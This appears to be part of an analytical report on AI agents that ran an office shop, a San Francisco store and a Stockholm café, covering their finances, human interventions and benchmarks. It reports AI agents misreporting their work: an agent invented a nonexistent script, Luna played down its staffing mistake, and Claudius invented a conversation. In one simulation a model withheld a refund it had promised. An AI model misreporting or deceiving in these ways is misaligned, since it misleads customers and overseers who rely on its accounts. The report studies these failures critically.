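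In a redesign, people change the agent or its tools after a failure, as Anthropic did with the new inventory system. When Seymour Cash and Claudius spent their nights discussing eternal transcendence, Anthropic wrote more forceful prompts. Claudius did not reliably learn from its own mistakes, so people learned most of the lasting lessons from phase one and built them into the software.

Once the new prompts work, the agent may be able to run without further redesign, and another shop could buy the improved version. But a test of autonomy has to start after the redesign ends. For example, researchers could leave the models, prompts and tools unchanged for three months and judge the shop only on those months. Anthropic instead kept changing the setup throughout phase two.

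### The hidden wholesaler

During phase one, Andon Labs also played the shop's wholesalers without Claudius knowing. Andon Labs had no reason to cheat the shop or drop it as a customer.

A new retailer has more trouble with suppliers than Claudius did. A wholesaler may set a minimum order, refuse credit to a business with no history, or demand payment in advance. Goods arrive late or broken, and occasionally a seller takes the money and disappears. Claudius was not wholly shielded from delay, since it promised customers unrealistic delivery times, but it never had to chase an outside firm for a missing order or replace a supplier that failed to deliver.

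Fraud may be the most serious omission. Claudius accepted a customer's word about a promised discount and a colleague's word about a vote. A fake wholesaler could have sent it an invoice for goods that didn't exist. If Claudius had paid $400 on such an invoice, it would have lost about twice what it lost in the whole first month. Nobody knows whether it would have paid, because no outside supplier could write to it.

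The arrangement had disadvantages for Claudius too. If Andon Labs bought the goods at ordinary retail prices and passed those on, bargaining could not have got the shop a trade discount. Claudius also could not switch to another restocking service. When an Andon Labs employee challenged a conversation about restocking that Claudius had invented, Claudius threatened to find "alternative options", but its email tool gave it no way to contact any. Anthropic admits that parts of the setup were somewhat deceptive and that Claudius discovered some of them. For example, Claudius found that it was using Slack, although its instructions had described email. Anthropic does not know whether these discoveries contributed to Claudius's later identity crisis.

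Buying from suppliers became more realistic in phase two, when Claudius could compare outside sellers through its web browser. The blocked letter to MIT suggests that by August 2025 the agents could also email outside organisations if a reviewer approved. But a person still made the payments and would probably have noticed an obviously fake seller, so supplier fraud remained largely untested. Credit also remained largely untested because the shop paid when it ordered.

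Dealing with real suppliers soon revealed a different weakness at Andon Labs' Stockholm café. Mona opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers, but on some days it ordered the bread too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Late orders matter more in a café than in the office shop, because a customer who wants lunch will go elsewhere, while an Anthropic employee could wait longer for a tungsten cube.

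### Late for 17 of 23 shifts

At Andon Market, the San Francisco store, Luna had a corporate card and much more freedom to spend than Claudius. The best-documented case of human help there involved a staffing decision that became famous as the first time an AI had fired a person.

The employee handbook Luna had written called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal for repeated lateness, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna mostly forgave this because the handbook was no longer in its working memory. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI store manager fired its first human* that Luna did give escalating warnings and arrange extra training over several months, but took no contractual action.

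Andon Labs then stepped in and asked Luna to do "a deep memory search" for the rules and to think about whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna recommended a formal warning, the first step in its own policy. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that someone from Andon Labs also told Luna about previous warnings, and that Luna agreed to dismissal only after further prompting. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) reports that Luna had suggested a conversation, so a person had to hold it.

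It would be more accurate to say that Andon Labs dismissed an employee on advice it had requested from Luna. The reminder was an intervention, since Luna was letting the problem continue, and the review served as permission for the dismissal. The question about the "right fit" was also leading, though Luna first recommended something milder than dismissal.

To its credit, Andon Labs disclosed all this and wrote that "we had to remind her to act". Its co-founder, Lukas Petersson, said that a human manager would have fired the worker much earlier. The company also replayed the case with other models and concluded that the most advanced would have reached the same verdict, while weaker ones would have hesitated more. This is useful evidence of how models judge a case once someone presents it to them, but Luna's main failure was that it didn't raise the matter itself. A better replay would begin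 with the first late shift and give no hints.

The Star names Claude Opus 4.8 as Luna's model and Stan names Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it is unclear where Luna belongs in that comparison.

### "No human decision-makers"

Andon Labs makes much stronger claims about its shops' autonomy. Petersson said at *Fortune*'s June 2026 conference that they operate without human "decision-makers", Lichtenberg reports, though people do the physical work. *Andon Labs*, the company's profile at its start-up investor Y Combinator, advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". Andon Labs also says its managers intervene only when the AI makes an illegal or unethical decision, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*.

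Tolerating a late employee is neither illegal nor unethical, so the dismissal does not fit that rule, but one exception does not make the whole claim false. In its blog post, written 13 days after the store opened, Luna wrote that it had ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, made consignment deals for art and changed staff schedules without a human approving any of it beforehand. It took broken tools and strategic uncertainties to "the Board", which presumably means people at Andon Labs. Slashdot quotes a reporter for the local news site SFGate, who wrote that people still had to "rubber stamp" any decision Luna made. Either Luna's account or the reporter's must be wrong, unless the rules changed between April and September.

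A clerk at the store told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI "that has a checklist". The AI, Luna, tracked deliveries and wrote to vendors, while he and his co-workers did the physical work. He sometimes ignored Luna's instructions to check something in the back because he did not want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna also kept mistaking an electrical cover for a loose coaster in photographs of the floor, and asked him to remove it.

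The clerk therefore did more than physical work. He also decided which instructions made sense, and an agent that cannot see the shop properly depends on someone doing this. He still called Luna a "decent manager" and liked its flexibility about time off. But an employee who spoke to Pirate Wires, possibly the same man, called his boss "a damn near non-entity".

Luna probably ran the purchasing, and the clerk ran much of the shop floor. The clerk's account doesn't show that he ran the whole business, since Luna had chosen the stock, prices and opening hours, and customers had to buy from it by telephone even when he was standing at the counter. Staff in ordinary shops ignore foolish instructions too, although a human manager could walk over and find out that the coaster was an electrical cover.

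### A weekly log of interventions

Publishing a weekly record of interventions could settle much of the argument about any trial of this kind. The record would give the number of interventions of each kind, who started each one, and the loss it prevented.

Someone on the forum Hacker News asked for logs of human and AI decisions at Luna's store. Luna replied with a description of its week, which is a poor substitute because an agent can misreport its own work. An office agent running on GPT-5 once told Andon Labs that it used a script to fill Amazon shopping carts for a person to approve. When Andon Labs questioned this, the agent gave a name for the script and a list of its inputs, but the script didn't exist. People should therefore compile the record of decisions from the original messages and payments.

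The "Happy Hour" sale, in which an office agent offered everything for $1, provides enough detail for one line.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Week | Unpublished, before 28 August 2025 |
| Kind and number | Rescue, 1 |
| Who started it | Someone questioned the sale's finances, and the agent then asked Andon Labs for guidance |
| Result | The agent cancelled Happy Hour orders |
| Loss prevented | $493,305 by the agent's estimate, with about $1,001 in the shop's account |

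The large figure, the cost of the promised goods less the revenue, is a poor measure of the money at risk because it includes a Tesla Cybertruck ordered for $1, and nobody would have bought one for the shop to hand over. But the shop could have spent the $1,001, which would have been enough to close it. In a good record, the host would write down both figures before it knew how things turned out.

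It matters who started an intervention because asking for help at the right moment is a management skill. The Happy Hour agent asked for help only after someone had pointed out the problem. The entry for the San Francisco dismissal would list Andon Labs as having started the intervention. The loss would be hard to estimate without knowing how late the worker was and how much each late opening or understaffed shift cost.

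The record would also need to include how many times the agent asked for permission. If a reviewer approves all 100 purchases an agent proposes, the check is close to a formality, but if the reviewer refuses 20 of them, the reviewer is helping to choose the stock. The record would need the date of each redesign too, so that readers could compare sales before and after it.

Counting human interventions would not take much extra work, because in August 2025 Andon Labs was already reading almost every customer interaction at its office machines and using other AI models to watch for misbehaviour. Anyone reporting the count would also have to say how closely people were watching, since interventions also fall when supervisors stop looking.

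### Don't human managers get help too?

Human shopkeepers also get help. A shopkeeper pays an accountant to prepare her tax return and a lawyer to read the lease, and her staff tell her when she has left a busy Saturday uncovered. She still runs the shop, so it would be unfair to count every human contribution against an AI agent.

A human shopkeeper also relies on helpers, but she chooses and pays them, and she can replace bad ones. She has to realise, before she signs a contract, that she needs a lawyer. Claudius paid for restocking, at least on paper, but it had only one firm to hire, and it got advice from Andon Labs for free. It had not hired the overseers who removed the false chief executive, or the colleague who happened to know the law on onion contracts.

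Some of the help at Andon Market passes this test better. Luna selected the store's staff, although Andon Labs formally employs them. According to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, Luna once decided on a whim not to staff a peak shopping period, then reversed the decision after talking to the team. That is ordinary management rather than a rescue, but the reminder about the late employee counts as a rescue because it came from the company that controlled Luna.

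Owners overrule human managers too. Boards dismiss chief executives, and a chain can impose spending limits and procedures on every branch. So it is reasonable to compare Luna with a salaried store manager who reports to a head office. But such a manager has human decision-makers above her, so anyone who makes this comparison can no longer claim that the store has none.

A fairer trial would give the agent a budget to hire independent porters, accountants and lawyers of its choice at market prices. Any help it hired would count as part of its own management, and the fees would go into the shop's accounts. The agent would also have to judge when advice was worth the money, since a lawyer's opinion on the onion contract, at $300 an hour for example, would have cost more than the onions.

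## What happened when AI agents ran shops open to the public?

Both shops that Andon Labs opened to the public in April 2026 lost money. Andon Market, the San Francisco store, took in about $25,000 in its first four months, less than its rent for that period. Andon Café in Stockholm had spent almost all its starting money by June. The agents in charge, Luna and Mona, could find suppliers, hire staff and set prices above cost, but they often bought things that few customers wanted or that the staff could not use.

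### What the published figures show

Luna had far more money than Claudius. Andon Labs put $100,000 in a bank account, gave Luna a debit card and signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* report. The store opened on 10 April. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had instructions to turn a profit. The café had a smaller budget and opened eight days later, going by the date in Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026).

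Each shop displays its finances on a screen, and reporters have published figures from the screens or from the founders. The most useful figures for the store in April are in Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026). Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* gives the September figures, citing a report by the German magazine *Der Spiegel*. The latest number is in a photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026).

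| Date in 2026 | Shop | Sales since opening | Money left | Other figures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | Store | $2,000 | Not given | About $15,000 spent on stock | Good Morning America |
| 25 April | Store | Not given | Not given | $13,000 "lost" | The Star |
| September | Store | About $25,000 | Just under $62,000 of $100,000 | About $26,000 for computing | Schäfer |
| 2 December | Store | Unclear | Unclear | $26,247.21 on the store's tablet, with no label | KQED |
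| Early May | Café | 44,000 kronor (about $4,659) in two weeks | Not given | Included publicity deals | PYMNTS |
| May | Café | Over $5,700 | Under $5,000 of just over $21,000 | Much of the spending was on set-up | Daily Sabah |
| June | Café | Not given | 18,486 of 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) | Money counted from 15 March | Nextgov/FCW |
| 12 November | Café | Fewer than ten purchases on most days | Not given | Token costs often matched or exceeded the day's revenue | Tuutti |

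In April, Andon Labs' co-founder Axel Backlund said of Luna that "now she is making a profit" (Pena, 2026, *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*), which does not fit the table. A day later the founders reported $2,000 in sales against $15,000 spent on stock. Backlund may have misspoken, or he may have meant that Luna sold things for more than they cost. Luna gave its target margin as the mid-30s per cent in Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*. At 35 per cent, $2,000 of sales would leave $700, but 13 days' rent came to about $3,250, so an independent retailer could not have stayed open on those results.

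The $13,000 figure is also doubtful. The Star reports it as a loss, but *What happens when AI runs a store*, from the technology newsletter Sources, reports that Luna had spent about that much. Both probably come from subtracting $2,000 of sales from $15,000 of stock. If so, the figure counts unsold stock as worthless but leaves out rent and wages.

Luna predicted a profit within three months. The founders thought this unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, and by September it was clear that they were right.

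### Does the store's balance include rent and wages?

The account balance almost certainly leaves out a large amount of spending. By September it had fallen by about $38,000 while customers had paid in about $25,000, so about $63,000 had left the account. Four months' rent ($30,000), the computing bill ($26,000) and the stock that Luna bought in April ($15,000) come to $71,000, before any wages or the painters who decorated the shop. The account therefore cannot have paid all these bills in full.

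The missing item may be the rent. In Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), the store's lead clerk says that the companies behind it will cover rent and operations for three years. The article wrongly describes Andon Labs as an arm of Anthropic, so it may not be exact about who pays. The missing item could instead be computing, if Andon Labs paid for it separately, and the figures would add up about as well.

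A rough monthly account shows how the store would have done if it had paid for everything.

| Line | Amount per month | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $6,250 | $25,000 over four months |
| Cost of goods | −$4,060 | Luna's target margin, taken as 35 per cent |
| Rent | −$7,500 | The lease |
| Wages | −$5,600 | Assumed: one clerk for 56 hours a week at $23 an hour |
| Computing | −$6,500 | $26,000 over four months |
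| Result | −$17,410 | Before insurance, power, payroll taxes and unsold stock |

Only the wages are a guess, based on real pay. In April the lead clerk earned $24 an hour and two colleagues earned $22, with no health benefits. By this calculation, the store lost about $70,000 in four months, nearly twice the fall in its bank balance. It would have lost money even with free labor and computing, because its trading margin was $2,190 and its rent was $7,500.

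The most surprising expense is computing, which cost about $32.50 for each of the roughly 800 items sold, more than their average price of about $31. Luna has instructions to work proactively around the clock, manages other agents, and has access to email, bookkeeping and security cameras. This work uses tokens even when the store has no customers. The monthly bill is more than ten times the $600 assumed in the worked account of the office shop. If Claudius and its colleagues had a similar bill, the office shop did not make a full-cost profit even in its good months.

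The number on the tablet in December is more likely to be the bank balance than total sales. If it were total sales, the store would have sold only about $1,250 of goods since the September report, a collapse in sales. If it is the balance, the store had used up roughly another $36,000 in about three months, faster than before. The tablet also listed Claude Fable 5.2 as Luna's model, but nobody has reported how long Luna had been running on it, so the number is weak evidence about whether a newer model runs a shop better.

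### The café's shrinking sales

In its first two weeks, the café averaged more than 3,000 kronor a day in sales, but more than a quarter of that seems to have come from two customers, the one who bought 300 free-coffee codes and the start-up that put its name on a pastry. Without them, the average was about 2,300 kronor a day, or about 38 purchases if we guess that a typical purchase was 60 kronor. By November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, so its trade may have fallen by three-quarters after people's initial curiosity passed.

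On the June day a Nextgov/FCW reporter visited, the café's balance dropped by 715 kronor before lunch. Nine purchases at 60 kronor each bring in 540 kronor, which is less than that drop.

Reports differ on how much money Mona started with. $21,000 is about 200,000 kronor at the exchange rate PYMNTS used, 100,000 less than the sum on the café's screen in June. Either Andon Labs added money in between, which neither report mentions, or one of the starting figures is wrong.

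The 94 per cent loss shown on the screen partly overstates how badly the café did. The first bills included a $13,000 deposit, presumably for the premises. If Mona paid it out of the budget, nearly half of the starting money went on a deposit that the landlord would normally return. Other set-up costs, such as equipment, also benefit a café for years. But the reports don't establish whether the account covers the rent, the baristas' wages or the tokens, so the true monthly loss could be larger than the balance suggests. November's sales are a better measure of how the café was doing, because fewer than ten purchases a day would not support a staffed café, however Andon Labs kept the accounts.

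### Candles, eggs and missing buns

Claudius's best-known mistakes were about prices. Luna and Mona made more of theirs in buying and scheduling.

Two weeks after the store opened, its front windows were empty and it had no sign outside. The shelves held two boxes of an imitation Connect Four game, four copies of a book about mushrooms, and candles in many shapes and sizes. On some of the T-shirts and mugs, Luna's smiley-face logo appeared as a plain circle. Luna had also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale.

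Luna avoided Claudius's habit of selling below cost. It told Sherwood News that it had bought a tungsten cube for $162 and priced it at $225, a margin of 28 per cent. But it sometimes overpriced items. It charged $48 for Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, and customers could see the regular price of $25 on the label underneath.

Schäfer reports that Luna bought much of its stock from Amazon, so it could not earn a margin on those products without charging more than Amazon did. At a 35 per cent margin, a candle holder that Luna bought for $20 would sell for about $31, and customers could order the same one online for $20. An independent gift shop usually buys at wholesale prices, so it can earn a margin without charging much more than an online seller. Luna told Sherwood News that it bought wholesale, and for some products it probably did. But the Axios reporter also thought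 that most of the range, apart from the branded goods, was probably available on Amazon.

Luna's scheduling errors were more basic. SFist (2026) reports that Luna forgot to schedule staff for the opening day and, later that month, left the store without staff for three days. The store, then about two weeks old, had to stay shut. Backlund told Pena that Luna then wrote a series of messages playing down the mistake. Claudius never had to plan a shift, because customers served themselves from the fridge.

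In Stockholm, the AI agent Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas said they could not cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes were spoiling, it bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones, according to Andon Labs' account as quoted by Willison. It also ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* mentions ten litres of cooking oil that no dish on the menu required. A barista put the oddest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

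Surplus napkins are a one-time expense and will eventually get used, although ten customers a day using two each would take 300 days to finish them. Bread is a harder test because the agent has to order the right amount on time every day. Mona sometimes ordered far too much and sometimes missed the bakery's deadline. It also missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and then paid for expensive emergency deliveries.

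Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited context window, since Mona lost track of any order that had dropped out of it. This explains the repeat orders well, and a reliable stock record would probably prevent many of them, as it seems to have helped Claudius. But it doesn't explain why Mona ordered eggs for a café with no stove. That mistake came more from not checking what the kitchen could cook before choosing ingredients than from forgetting.

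After Mona's switch to GPT-5.5, the barista Kajetan Grzelczak noticed that it now checked supplies down to the box, and asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns and whether anyone had tried to sell them some. When the reporter asked for a cinnamon bun, Mona had not ordered any, and most of the menu was unavailable. Mona had also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff. One visit is too little evidence to conclude that the new model was worse than the old one, but Mona's closer supervision had not fixed its ordering problems.

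### Buying for people who don't say what they want

Claudius often filled colleagues' requests, but Luna had to choose the stock for an empty shop on Union Street without any requests to guide it. After opening, the shop sold only about seven items a day, which gave Luna very little evidence about what to stock. If it carried a hypothetical 200 products, each would sell about once a month on average. Luna would need several months to tell whether a product was unpopular or had sold poorly by chance, and by then it would already have paid for the next delivery. Human shopkeepers have the same shortage of evidence, but they make up for it with experience of the trade and by watching what customers pick up and put down.

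Backlund made a similar distinction on Good Morning America. He said Luna knew it had to buy items, set reasonable prices and find people to run the store, and could do "all of those tasks individually", but he thought something more strategic might be missing. The results fit that description, although the April figures he was discussing covered less than two weeks of trade.

Luna found one sensible way around the problem by taking ceramics and other work from local artists on consignment, so the shop pays the maker only after a piece has sold. Like Claudius's pre-order service, this carries little risk. It also means people come to the agent with a product, as Anthropic's staff did. One artist told Axios that she had filled in forms and negotiated with Luna over which pieces it would display and on what terms. By September, local makers were also selling tea and children's books in the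 store.

Staff supplied some of the information that customers did not. A barista told Mona that sandwiches made in advance were going bad before anyone bought them, and Mona agreed to stop making them ahead. At the store, Leah Stamm of Andon Labs asked Luna to reconsider its automatic orders of bottled water. By Luna's account, it then realised it could offer tap water for free. Both agents responded well to problems that someone else had noticed.

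Some strangers behaved more like Anthropic's staff than like ordinary shoppers. A clerk told Sources that the most consistent thing customers did was ask Luna for a discount. One visitor tried to bargain over a $75 hoodie and to get Luna to reveal the store's margins, and failed at both. Claudius might well have given in. This is one customer's account, but together with the store's high prices, it suggests that generosity was no longer the main commercial weakness with Luna.

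### Why the office and the street are hard to compare

The gap between the office shop's late profits and the public shops' losses doesn't measure how much harder it is to run a shop open to the public, because too many other things differed. Claudius ran on Claude models and sold snacks, metal cubes and branded goods. Luna ran on a later Claude model and sold gifts and books. Mona ran first on Gemini and then on GPT-5.5, and sold perishable food in another country. The agents also had different tools, and both public shops had wages to pay.

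The host also hurt the store by choosing the street and signing the lease before Luna had sold anything. At a 35 per cent margin, Luna needed about $21,400 of sales a month to cover the rent alone, more than three times its actual sales. A human owner who could not see how to reach that figure would have looked for a cheaper site.

Andon Labs also made buying awkward on purpose. The founders told the *New York Times* that they had left out price tags so that customers would have to talk to Luna, which quoted each price over a telephone. Schäfer attributes the idea to Luna, but the founders' admission is better evidence. The human staff eventually added price tags, though Luna still set the prices. Some shoppers must have left before then without picking up the phone, and it would be unfair to count those lost sales against the agent.

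Press coverage, by contrast, brought in extra customers. The *New York Times* and national television visited the store in its first month, which is unusual for a new gift shop, and some customers made a special trip because they had heard about the experiment. Luna wrote in its blog post that novelty "brings people in once". The café's November sales may therefore be a better guide to its ordinary trade than its April sales, and the store's later sales could likewise be a better guide than its early ones.

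SFist reported in April that the host's founders did not expect the store to be lucrative, and the lead clerk told Axios that "we're not pushing sales". Lukas Petersson said the store was meant to show what current models could do and to find their failures early. He also hoped to swap in better models during the three-year lease until one made money, though few independent shops could wait that long for a profit.

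### How do new human-run shops do?

Many new businesses also lose money at first, and some close quickly, but most last more than a year. US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures have long shown about four in five new private-sector workplaces still operating after a year and about half after five years.

Survival is a poor measure for the AI-run shops, however. The Bureau counts a workplace as surviving while it employs people, so Andon Market survives for as long as Andon Labs pays the clerks. It is more useful to calculate how long an independent owner could have kept the store going with the same sales. If she had $100,000, spent $15,000 of it on opening stock and then replaced only what she sold, she would have $85,000 left to cover losses. That would last about five months with all the costs in the monthly account, or nearly eight without the computing bill.

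An owner who worked at the counter unpaid could keep the shop open for about 16 months. Many new shopkeepers do this, but the AI-run store can't, because Luna's work costs money every month and somebody else still has to staff the shop.

On these figures, an independent store that traded like Andon Market would probably have closed in its first year unless the owner took no pay. That puts it among the weaker new businesses, but a human novice with the same $100,000, $7,500 rent and orders to make customers phone for prices might have failed just as fast.

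Comparing agents with human managers would require both to run shops under the same conditions. Andon Labs could open several small shops with equal rents and budgets, give half to agents and half to people with some retail experience, and publish each shop's monthly sales, stock and full costs, including the human managers' salaries and the agents' tokens. The AI-run shops would still benefit more from press attention, so the first few months should count for less than the later ones.

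A cheaper version would use the existing store, Andon Market. A human manager could run it for three months with the same clerks and stock budget, then hand it back to Luna. One swap would not settle much, because sales vary by season, but it would show whether a human manager could sell more than seven items a day on Union Street.

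## When does success or failure in an easy shop tell us about a harder business?

Failure in an easy shop is evidence about a harder business when the fault behind it would also cause trouble there. Success is weaker evidence, because a harder business may require abilities that the easy shop didn't. Both kinds of evidence soon go out of date, because AI developers keep replacing their models.

### The argument from failure

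A sceptic could turn the office shop's first month into a short argument:

Premise 1: The office shop was easier to run than a real business.

Premise 2: The agent failed in the office shop.

Conclusion: The agent would fail in a real business.

The office shop was easier to run overall than a real business, because Claudius had free space, no rival shops and customers who told it what they wanted. But it also had customers who lied for fun, which few street shops have, and an agent can fail an easy test because of the one hard thing in it. Its failures are therefore evidence about a harder business only where ordinary customers would expose the same faults.

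Selling the tungsten cubes below cost was a fault of this kind. Claudius quoted prices without looking up its costs, and an agent that does this will lose money on honest customers too. The cubes may account for most of the first month's loss. The invented discount codes are weaker evidence, since strangers in a street shop would have fewer chances to argue about the price.

The conclusion applies only to the agent that failed, Claude Sonnet 3.7 with a particular prompt and set of tools. Anthropic had replaced all of these by the end of 2025, so the cubes don't show that the AI now running the shop can't price goods. But Anthropic found the same eagerness to please in the newer models, so the first month remained a useful guide to how they would handle pushy customers, though not to how they would set prices.

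### The argument from success

An optimist could argue from the shop's later months instead:

Premise 1: The agent traded at a margin in the office shop.

Premise 2: A real business needs the same abilities.

Conclusion: The agent could run a real business.

The first premise is fair for late 2025, though the margin may not have covered all the shop's costs, and people had stopped some bad deals before the shop lost money on them.

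The second premise is ambiguous. A real business needs to find goods, price them above cost and complete sales, but the conclusion follows only if it needs nothing else. An independent retailer also has to guess what strangers want, respond to rivals and obey the law. At Andon Labs' San Francisco store, Luna usually priced goods above cost and the store still lost money. The losses may be due more to the expensive site than to Luna, but they show that pricing goods above cost is not enough to make a profit.

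A real business also needs its agent to be reliable. After the second phase, Anthropic wrote that a wide gap remained between "capable" and "completely robust". If an agent places 20 orders a week and gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, it will get through a week without a mistake only about 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, that rises to about 82 per cent. Such mistakes mattered less in the lunchroom, where an employee could wait another week for a novelty, than they would in a café, which would have no sandwiches to sell that day if its bread order were wrong.

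### How much should one result change anyone's mind?

A loss in an easy shop is more informative than a profit. In an invented example, 20 of 100 agents could run a real business. In the easy shop, 90 per cent of these capable agents make a profit, but so do 60 per cent of the others. Of the 66 agents that make a profit, 18 are capable, so a profit raises the chance that an agent is capable from 20 per cent to only 27 per cent. Of the 34 that lose money, two are capable, so a loss lowers that chance to about 6 per cent.

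Now suppose the customers play tricks that cost every agent money, so that only 60 per cent of the capable agents and 30 per cent of the others make a profit.

| Shop | Chance of being capable before the test | After a profit | After a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, with honest customers | 20% | 27% | 6% |
| Easy, with customers who play tricks | 20% | 33% | 12.5% |

The office shop's first loss and later profits are both weaker evidence than they look, because staff tricks make a loss less damning and a profit more impressive. The first loss came while staff were playing tricks enthusiastically, so it belongs nearer the second row. The later profits came partly after staff had begun to tire of pressing for discounts, which puts those profits nearer the first row.

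### In defence of unrealistic tests

The psychologist Douglas Mook argued that many experiments can be useful without resembling the real world, although this report has so far judged the office shop by how closely it resembles a real business. His paper *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) argues that researchers often don't intend to generalise from the laboratory to the world. They may want to know whether something can happen at all, even if it rarely does. They may also be testing a theory that predicts what people should do in the laboratory, so the laboratory is the right place to test it.

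Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, adds that close resemblance can even make it harder to test a theory. In his example, either rain or someone washing the road could explain a wet freeway. Wet streets in a nearby town would resemble the freeway, but both explanations could account for them too. Wet leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree look nothing like a road, but they favour rain because someone washing a road would hardly reach them. Chow thinks Mook may have conceded too much by stressing that results need not generalise, since an artificial observation may be just what is needed to test a theory.

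Claudius's habit of giving in to customers is a good case for this approach. Anthropic suspects that training its models to be helpful led them to make business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Another possible explanation is that Claudius didn't know it was losing money. In phase two, Claudius could see what it had paid for each item and still gave in to the more determined staff, so ignorance of costs cannot be the whole explanation.

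A sharper test would be even less like a shop, with no fridge or real customers. Researchers could take one model before and after its helpfulness training, show both versions an item's cost, and have a scripted customer ask each for a discount several hundred times. If Anthropic is right, the version with the training should give in more often. Neither of Anthropic's reports describes such a test.

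The theory has to explain why, in Andon Labs' simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then withheld it to save money, although Anthropic trains all its Claude models to be helpful. Opus 4.6 is a later model than the shop's, and its instructions made the final bank balance the only measure of success, so either difference could be the cause. Training in helpfulness may make an agent generous in a friendly office chat but have little effect under a strict profit target. Mook's defence allows for this, because showing that something can happen doesn't show how often it does.

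The same defence works well for finding suppliers. Claudius found two real sellers of Dutch chocolate milk with an ordinary search tool, so it hardly matters that Andon Labs was secretly playing the wholesaler at the time. One case is enough to show that an agent can find suppliers, though it doesn't show that the agent can get credit from them or order on time. Mona, for example, opened accounts with real bakeries for the Stockholm café and then missed their deadlines.

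Mook also notes that artificial conditions can strengthen a general claim. If the $100 offer for Irn-Bru was serious, missing it counts more against Claudius than missing a similar chance in a busy street shop would, because the profit was easier to see.

The defence doesn't cover the shop's profit figures, because a claim about how much money an agent would make elsewhere depends on how closely the shop resembles the other business. A change of setting can even reverse a result. In *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, the researcher Mitchell warns of a real chance that the laboratory will point in the wrong direction. For example, Anthropic's prompts to check costs and delivery times helped in the lunchroom, but the same checks might slow down a street shop and lose it sales to a faster rival.

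### Two gaps that people confuse

The office shop's first results differ from a real business in late 2026 in two ways: the shop didn't have to deal with rent or rivals, and it was run by 2025 models. Resolving one difference doesn't resolve the other. Sceptics who laugh at the tungsten cubes ignore that models have improved since then, and optimists who point to the better models may forget that even a perfect record in an office shop wouldn't show whether a model can handle rent and rivals.

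| Comparison | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Office shop, early and late 2025 | Models, tools, prompts and number of sites | Losses gave way to mostly profitable weeks |
| Vending-Bench 2, February and November 2026 | The leading model | Best average balance rose from about $8,000 to $16,484 |
| Office shop in late 2025 and San Francisco store in 2026 | Setting, goods, costs and model | Profitable weeks gave way to losses |

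The simulation shows the models' progress most clearly, because the task stayed much the same while the highest balance doubled in nine months. No comparable test measures the difference between settings. Andon Labs would have to run the same unchanged agent in an office shop and a street shop at the same time to measure it.

One partial substitute comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ran the office shop in the later part of phase two. When researchers tested it that autumn on a very different kind of paid work, it did very badly.

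### Paid work without a shop

That test was the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which consists of 240 freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI, developed it. Most projects came from freelancers on Upwork, who sold the researchers their original instructions, input files and finished work. The projects include architectural drawings, video animation, product design and data analysis. They took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200.

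An agent receives the instructions and files and must produce the finished work. For each project, three human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent does at least as well as the professional.

In October 2025 the best agent on the index, Manus, automated six of the 240 projects, or 2.5 per cent. Sonnet 4.5 automated five, or 2.1 per cent, and would have earned $1,280 of a possible $143,991. The office shop was having profitable weeks at about the same time as a model it used was failing nearly all of these projects. This is good evidence against treating the shop's profits as a sign of general economic competence. It doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 would have failed at other shops, because much of the index is design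 and video work that no shopkeeper needs.

The leading score then rose more than sixteenfold in the 13 months to November 2026. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July update, gives Claude Fable 5 an automation rate of 16.1 per cent. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) put Fable 5.2 at 41.3 per cent and both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21 per cent.

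Better models do not account for all of that growth. By July, a second agent was inspecting the work as a demanding client would and sending it back for correction. The agents could also spend more. Fable 5 had up to $150 per project and its competitors had up to $50, while no agent in the original test spent more than $30. The reviews and the larger budget may explain some of the growth, much as new tools and prompts explain some of the office shop's recovery. Anyone measuring the gap between models needs to know which of these changes helped, though an owner who just wants the work done may not care.

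The test leaves out most of what Luna does. To keep it standardised, Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, teamwork, open-ended jobs and projects that require contact with the client. They also excluded work whose value takes time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. These rules removed whole categories, including recruiting, project management, customer service and marketing. The researchers warn that an AI with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the excluded kinds of work.

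| Task in running a shop | Place in the Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|
| Researching products and markets | Included |
| Designing a logo or branded goods | Included |
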